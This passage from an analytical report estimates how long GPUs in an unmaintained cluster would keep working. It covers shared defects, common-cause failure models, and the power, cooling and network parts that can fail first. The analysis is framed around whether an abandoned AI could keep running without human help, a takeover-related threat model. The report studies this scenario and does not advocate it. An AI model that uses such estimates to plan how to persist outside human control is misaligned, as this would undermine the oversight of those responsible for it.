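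Larger satellites would be more informative. At the same rate, about six of the 72 GPUs in NVIDIA's planned system would fail in the first year. A few dozen such satellites would provide the first good measurement of how quickly modern GPUs fail when nobody can replace them, if their owners published the failure data.

### Power and cooling may fail before the chips

All of these lifetime estimates assume that the GPUs keep receiving electricity and cooling. If the power failed after a few months, the cluster would stop then, whether its GPUs could have lasted four years or twenty. Natick got its power from the Orkney grid, which people operated throughout the trial. AI Impacts and Cotra both regard the grid as an immediate problem for an AI without human help. Critics reply that solar panels could run for many years, and that some hydroelectric and nuclear plants could operate for weeks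 or months without staff.

A cooling failure can stop a cluster even faster. In Turyshev's orbital design, a computing module overheats in less than a minute without cooling. The module can shut down to prevent damage, but it can't do work until cooling returns.

Training records are a poor guide to these risks. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the Llama 3 interruptions and power supplies caused three, but the list of causes has no separate entry for the site's own power and cooling equipment.

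A failure in one of these shared systems can also disable every GPU at once. Suppose a site has one cooling plant, and the hazard of a breakdown that nobody can fix remotely is 10 percent per year. After 7.7 years, there is a 46 percent chance that the plant still works and about half of the GPUs are usable, and a 54 percent chance that none are. A second plant would help unless it had the same defect as the first.

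## How much does a shared defect change the estimate?

Titan can be used to test the usual method because its early and later failure rates are both on record. In its first two years it had about one GPU failure a week, or 0.28 percent of its 18,688 GPUs a year. At that constant hazard, half of them would still work after 0.693/0.0028, or about 250 years. At the peak of the wave, Titan lost 12 nodes a day. Half would be gone in 2.1 years at that rate, or in 3.0 years if the daily losses shrank in proportion to the number of survivors.

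The early forecast would have looked precise, because two years at one failure a week is about 104 failures, enough for a 95 percent interval of roughly 205 to 305 years. But the same rate predicts about 320 failures between the machine's full release in 2013 and its shutdown in 2019. The original GPUs had 4,220 failures in the lifetime records, even though technicians removed thousands of others before they could fail.

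The comparison is rough because the two rates count different things. The weekly figure counts jobs stopped by GPU errors, including transient ones. The daily figure from Zimmer and colleagues counts lost nodes, and not every lost node had a dead GPU. If only half of them did, half of the fleet would still be working after 5.9 years at a constant hazard. But removing transient errors from the weekly figure would also raise the 250-year estimate, so the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 40 or more. The peak rate also doesn't predict when Titan would have reached half capacity, since nobody knows how long the peak would have lasted without replacements.

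### Why a larger fleet doesn't help

Suppose every unit in a fleet has the same probability P of surviving to some date, and the owner is unsure what P is because the units may share a defect. Once P is known, the units fail independently. The share of N units that survives then has the variance

Var(share) = E[P(1 − P)]/N + Var(P)

The first term measures the effect of chance, averaged over the possible values of P, and it shrinks as the fleet grows. The second measures the owner's uncertainty about P and doesn't depend on the fleet size, N.

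The second term doesn't shrink as the fleet grows, because every pair of units contributes to it. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) applies the same model to borrowers and gives the covariance between any two of them as the variance of their shared default probability. A fleet of N units has about N² ordered pairs, and each adds Var(P) to the variance of the number of survivors. The surviving share is that number divided by N, so its variance is divided by N², which leaves Var(P).

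An example with illustrative inputs shows the size of the effect. A fleet has the Llama 3 hazard of 0.09 a year. There is also a 20 percent chance that its GPUs share a defect that kills 60 percent of them, spread evenly between ages 3.5 and 4.5. After five years, 64 percent of the GPUs still work if there is no defect and 26 percent if there is. The table gives the standard deviation of the surviving share, in percentage points:

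| GPUs in the fleet | From ordinary luck | From the possible defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

With 100,000 GPUs, the surviving share is about as uncertain as it would be for ten or eleven fully independent GPUs.

Insurers have the same problem when one crisis can raise claims on every policy. Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013), in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, calculated how much an insurer must charge per policy, beyond the average claim of 10, to pay for the capital it holds against bad years. If no crisis can occur, this charge falls from 3.00 with one policy to 0.03 with 10,000. With a 1 percent chance of a crisis, the charge is still 2.84 with 10,000 policies.

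A 0.1 percent chance of a crisis hardly changes an insurer's charge if the insurer plans for the 99th-percentile loss, because the crisis is too rare to reach that percentile. The same chance raises the charge about ninefold if the insurer plans for the average of the worst 1 percent of losses. A forecast of a cluster's median lifetime misses an unlikely defect in the same way. When the chance of a defect is 20 percent, the median is the lifetime of a fleet without one.

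### Models of common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have several ways to model failures with a shared cause. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which splits each part's failure rate into independent failures and events that disable the whole group:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), with β = λ(common)/λ

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical values of β as 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. If β is 5 percent and λ is 0.09 a year, an event that destroys the entire fleet has a rate of 0.0045 a year. The other failures alone would halve the fleet in 8.1 years, and the chance of a fleet-destroying event before then is 3.6 percent.

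Engineers can also estimate β from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses one that scores a system on eight features. The worst score on all eight gives a β of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001.

Titan was well outside this range. If one failure a week was its ordinary rate, the wave caused more than 90 percent of the recorded failures of its original GPUs, so an owner can't assume that 0.3 is the worst case for a GPU fleet. The checklist was designed for nuclear control systems and for failures that happen together, and Titan's record doesn't discredit it for that use.

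The Marshall-Olkin model allows events that disable only part of a group. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) describes the general idea: every possible set of parts has its own shock, and a part lives until the first shock that includes it. For two GPUs,

T₁ = min(A, C) and T₂ = min(B, C)

where A and B are the times of shocks that hit one GPU each, and C is the time of a shock that hits both. In the Marshall-Olkin case, all these times follow exponential distributions. A large fleet has far too many possible sets to treat separately, so engineers use simplified versions. In the binomial failure rate model, for example, each shock kills every working part with the same probability.

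The correlation between two parts is not enough to predict how many will fail at once, and the choice of model matters more as a fleet grows. Lagos and Ávila adjusted six models so that the chance of any two parts failing together was the same in all of them, as was the average life of each part. With 30 parts and β at 5 percent, the first failure took out an average of 1.05 parts in one model and 1.91 in another. For a fleet of Titan's size, 18,688 GPUs, their formulas still give an average of 1.05 in the beta-factor model, because nearly all failures involve a single GPU and only a rare event destroys the whole fleet. In their version of the binomial model, which has no independent failures, each shock destroys about 5 percent of the fleet, or 934 GPUs.

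Neither model suits a slow wave, in which GPUs fail on different days over months or years. A shared-frailty model comes closer. It multiplies every unit's hazard by the same unknown number Z:

h(t) = Z × h₀(t)

Z might represent hot air or poor material. *Reliability of systems with dependent components based on lattice polynomial description* (2011) applies the same idea to parts in a shared environment, where lifetimes are independent once the temperature, pressure and other conditions are known.

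But if Z is constant, a fleet's early failures reveal it. After two years and 104 failures, Titan's operators could have estimated their hazard to within about 10 percent, and a plain frailty model would have told them that most of the uncertainty was gone. A better model for a wave gives the defect its own hazard, which begins late:

h(t) = λ + D × w(t)

D is 1 if the fleet has the defect and 0 if it doesn't. Given D, the GPUs still fail independently. Because w(t) is zero until the defect matures, the early failure record contains no information about D, as happened at Titan.

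The drawback is that the owner has to supply both the chance of a defect and its timing. According to *A Doubly-Flexible Model Based on Generalized Gamma Frailty for Two-component Load-sharing Systems* (2025), nobody can check how well a shared-frailty model fits, because the frailty cannot be observed. The bathtub curve is little help with the timing. *AIReSim* states that systematic failures used to occur mainly at the two ends of the curve but are becoming more common in the middle.

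### Turyshev's formula and its limits

Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, published in August, adds shared events to the hazard rate. An event of kind d happens λ(d) times a year and permanently removes a fraction φ(d) of the cluster's capacity:

λ(effective) = λ(independent) + Σ φ(d) × λ(d)

The defect in the example has a 20 percent chance of appearing over 7.7 years, or a rate of 0.029 a year. The defect removes 60 percent of the fleet, so it adds 0.017 to the annual hazard of 0.09, and the formula gives 6.5 years as the time until half of the GPUs are left. But no fleet in the example reaches half at that age, because a fleet with the defect gets there at about 4.0 years and one without it at 7.7.

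Turyshev warns that the chance of losing a mission depends on the whole distribution of how much capacity an event removes and for how long, as well as on the average. For example, an event that removes 6 percent of a cluster once a decade and one that removes 60 percent once a century both add 0.006 per year to the hazard. Over 7.7 years, the second has a 93 percent chance of not occurring, but it cripples the cluster if it does. Without repairs, any permanent loss lasts for the rest of the cluster's life. Turyshev recommends testing a design against severe cases, such as the loss of every node that runs one firmware release.

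He also distinguishes errors in the model itself, such as an omitted shared cause, from chance and poorly known rates. He considers model errors the most dangerous because averaging over more identical units does not reduce them. He calculates that it takes about 300 node-years without a catastrophic loss to show that a node's yearly risk of one is below 1 percent. Even that record would not rule out a defect that appears only with age.

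### Half capacity at four years or at eight

The effect on running time depends on how many GPUs the owner needs:

| Share of GPUs needed | Years without the defect | Years with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 15.4 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 25.6 | 15.4 |

An owner who needs 75 percent loses nothing, because ordinary failures use up the margin before the defect appears. One who needs half loses almost half of the running time. Since there is a 20 percent chance of the shorter time, the average is 7.0 years and the standard deviation is

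(7.7 − 4.0) × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5 years

With 100,000 independent GPUs and a known hazard, the standard deviation was 13 days.

Both owners in the bottom two rows lose about ten years, because losing 60 percent of a fleet equals 10.2 years of ordinary failures at this rate. The longest times are the least realistic because they leave out ordinary wear-out. If all GPUs wore out at 12 years, an owner who needed 10 percent of them would run out then with or without the defect.

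### Changing the inputs

The ordinary failure rate turns out to matter very little if the fleet has the defect. The next table uses the rates from the estimates for unmaintained clusters and keeps the defect the same:

| Ordinary hazard per year | Half left, no defect | Half left, with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 4.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 3.2% | 22 years | 4.2 years |
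| 0.36% | 190 years | 4.3 years |

The estimates of a cluster's life differ by a factor of almost fifty if there is no shared defect, but by no more than nine months if there is one. Good everyday reliability makes a cluster last longer only if no shared defect ends its life first, so a defect changes the most optimistic estimates most.

The severity of the defect matters up to a point. With the hazard back at 0.09:

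| Share of GPUs that the defect kills | Half left after | 10% left after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years | 25.6 years |
| 10% | 6.5 years | 24.4 years |
| 30% | 4.4 years | 21.6 years |
| 60% | 4.0 years | 15.4 years |
| 90% | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |

For an owner who needs half of the GPUs, a defect that kills 30 percent is almost as bad as one that kills 90 percent, because either brings the fleet below half during the wave. An owner who needs only a tenth could keep running for a long time despite most defects, but not one that kills nearly all the GPUs.

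The wave's timing has a more direct effect. If the wave came two years earlier, half of the GPUs would be left after 2.2 years instead of 4.0. If it came at 7.5 years, it would hardly matter to this owner, because close to half of the GPUs would have failed by then anyway.

The 20 percent chance of a shared defect is a guess, because there are too few records of past waves to measure it. The standard deviation of the halfway date is 1.5 years at 20 percent, 0.8 years at 5 percent and 1.9 years at 50 percent. Even a 5 percent chance therefore creates more uncertainty than the limited number of Llama 3 interruptions, which accounts for about six months.

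### Correlation also makes long lives more likely

The example adds the defect to a hazard of 0.09 a year, so the fleet does worse on average. A fairer test of correlation would keep the average fixed and change only how the failures are grouped, as Lagos and Ávila do. Averaged over fleets with and without the defect, 56 percent of the GPUs in the example survive five years. Independent GPUs with the same five-year survival would have a constant hazard of 0.116 a year, and half of them would be left after 6.0 years. The correlated fleet has a 20 percent chance of falling to half at 4.0 years and an 80 percent chance of falling to half at 7.7 years.

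By this standard, correlation makes both an early collapse and a long life more likely. This matters for whether an abandoned AI could keep running for seven years, because a fleet whose GPUs fail independently has almost no chance of still having half of them working by then.

Whether to add a shared defect to the estimate depends on the source of the failure rate. The Llama 3 rate comes from 54 days of training, so it can't include a defect that takes 3.5 years to appear, and adding the defect is correct. A rate averaged over the full lives of many fleets would already include some waves of failures, so adding a defect to it would count the same risk twice.

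### Mixing several kinds of GPU

A cluster with several hardware generations is less likely to lose everything to one defect. Suppose it has equal numbers of four kinds of GPU, all installed together, and each kind has its own 20 percent chance of the same defect:

| Kinds with the defect | Probability | Half left after | 10% left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 7.7 years | 25.6 years |
| 1 | 41% | 5.9 years | 23.8 years |
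| 2 | 15% | 4.4 years | 21.6 years |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.1 years | 18.9 years |
| 4 | 0.2% | 4.0 years | 15.4 years |

Mixing four kinds of GPU helps an owner who needs 10 percent of them working. The standard deviation of how long the cluster stays above that level falls from 4.1 years to 1.6, and the average rises slightly. Mixing helps much less if the owner needs half of them working. The standard deviation falls only from 1.5 years to 1.3, and the average drops from 7.0 years to 6.4. The chance that at least one of the four kinds has a defect is 59 percent, and losing most of one kind makes the cluster fall to half almost two years sooner.

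The calculation assumes that the defects are independent, which is optimistic if a supplier sells the same resistor or memory chip to several GPU makers. It also assumes that software can move work between different kinds of GPU, and Meta's experience suggests that it can. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Meta trained tens of models on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and the training losses differed by no more than 0.3 percent. However, engineers first had to fix the AMD GPUs' early faults and improve their monitoring data.

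Turyshev recommends staggering the ages and manufacturing lots of parts by replacing a few at a time. A cluster without maintenance can't do this, but its builders could buy from different lots at the start. That would protect it from a bad lot, but not from a design flaw.

### Milder defects and cooler GPUs

A defect may leave most of a fleet unharmed. Blue Waters replaced only 2.9 percent of its GPUs. Even if the defect had caused every replacement, a loss that small would make the halfway date in the example only about four months earlier. Differences between units can also spread the failures over a longer period. If the defect took three years instead of one to destroy the same 60 percent, half of the fleet would last 4.7 years instead of 4.0.

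Analysts can also overstate shared risks by grouping parts too broadly. The NRC has acknowledged that uncertainties in its modeling could in some cases lead it to overestimate the risk of common-cause failures. With Idaho National Laboratory, it identified a need for better guidance on how to choose the group of components and how to treat failures that affect more than one reactor unit. Choosing a group is just as difficult for GPUs, as the different outcomes at Titan and Blue Waters show.

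An unmaintained cluster might also run its GPUs less hard, and cooler GPUs should wear out more slowly. Under NIST's equation, cooling a part from 40 to 30 °C could make it last 1.8 times as long. If the defect developed that much more slowly, the wave would start at 6.3 years and end at 8.1, and half of the fleet would last 6.6 years. That would recover most of the running time lost to the defect.

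This benefit may not last if the amount of work stays the same. In a load-sharing system, the remaining parts take over the load of failed ones, which makes them more likely to fail too. If every GPU started at half load, the remaining GPUs would be at full load once half had failed. Software could prevent this by reducing the total work as GPUs fail. Lower load also wouldn't help with a defect that doesn't depend on heat, such as a faulty firmware counter.

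### Pumps, switches and other small shared parts

A part that costs far less than a GPU can put dozens of healthy ones out of use. Suppose each rack has 72 GPUs, one coolant pump and one network switch, and that the pump and the switch each have a hazard of 0.05 a year. These rates are also illustrative. A GPU is usable only while all three work, so its effective hazard is

0.09 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.19 a year

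Half of the GPUs are then usable after 3.6 years instead of 7.7. At that point, 72 percent of the GPUs still work, but almost a third of those are idle because their pump or switch has failed. Turyshev's formula gives the same hazard. Each rack is a tiny fraction of a large cluster, but the many racks together add 0.10 to the hazard.

Network links could be worse. *MCCL* uses a mean link life of five years to illustrate how often jobs stop. If each GPU had one link and every link failure were permanent, half of the GPUs would be unusable in 2.4 years. This is a pessimistic case because many link faults are temporary, but it shows how far off an estimate based only on GPUs could be.

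Duplicate parts help, at least for a while. If each rack had two pumps and two switches and needed only one of each, half of the GPUs would be usable for 6.1 years. The benefit shrinks with age because nobody replaces the first pump to fail.

This changes the usual view of common causes, which comes from plants with repair crews. If two pumps each have a hazard of 0.05 a year, with a β of 10 percent, and technicians replace a failed pump within a week, shared causes disable the pair about 60 times as often as two independent failures do. If nobody repairs the pumps for 7.7 years, independent failures alone have an 8.6 percent chance of disabling both, compared with 3.8 percent for a shared cause.

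Those figures assume a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for pumps. Turyshev lists pumps, batteries, bearings and capacitors as parts that often need a wear-out model. If all the pumps in a cluster were identical and wore out in the sixth year, both pumps in each rack would stop at about the same time, while about 60 percent of the GPUs still worked. Keeping the second pump off until the first failed would help if wear depended on running time.

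The layout of the cooling system also affects how much hardware one leak can disable. In orbit, a puncture in one large coolant loop can disable everything connected to it, so Turyshev calls for each 100-kilowatt node to have at least four loops that operators can isolate from one another. A leak could also disable a loop in a data center on the ground. Remotely controlled valves would limit the loss to one section if they still worked after years without use.

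Some parts slow down instead of failing. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, and says those from faulty hardware can last much longer. A survival curve counts a slow node as working, but in synchronized training that node delays every other node. Software can exclude a slow switch, but the cluster then also loses the healthy GPUs behind it. If the cluster answers separate requests instead of training one model, the GPUs behind a slow switch can keep working at reduced speed without delaying the rest.
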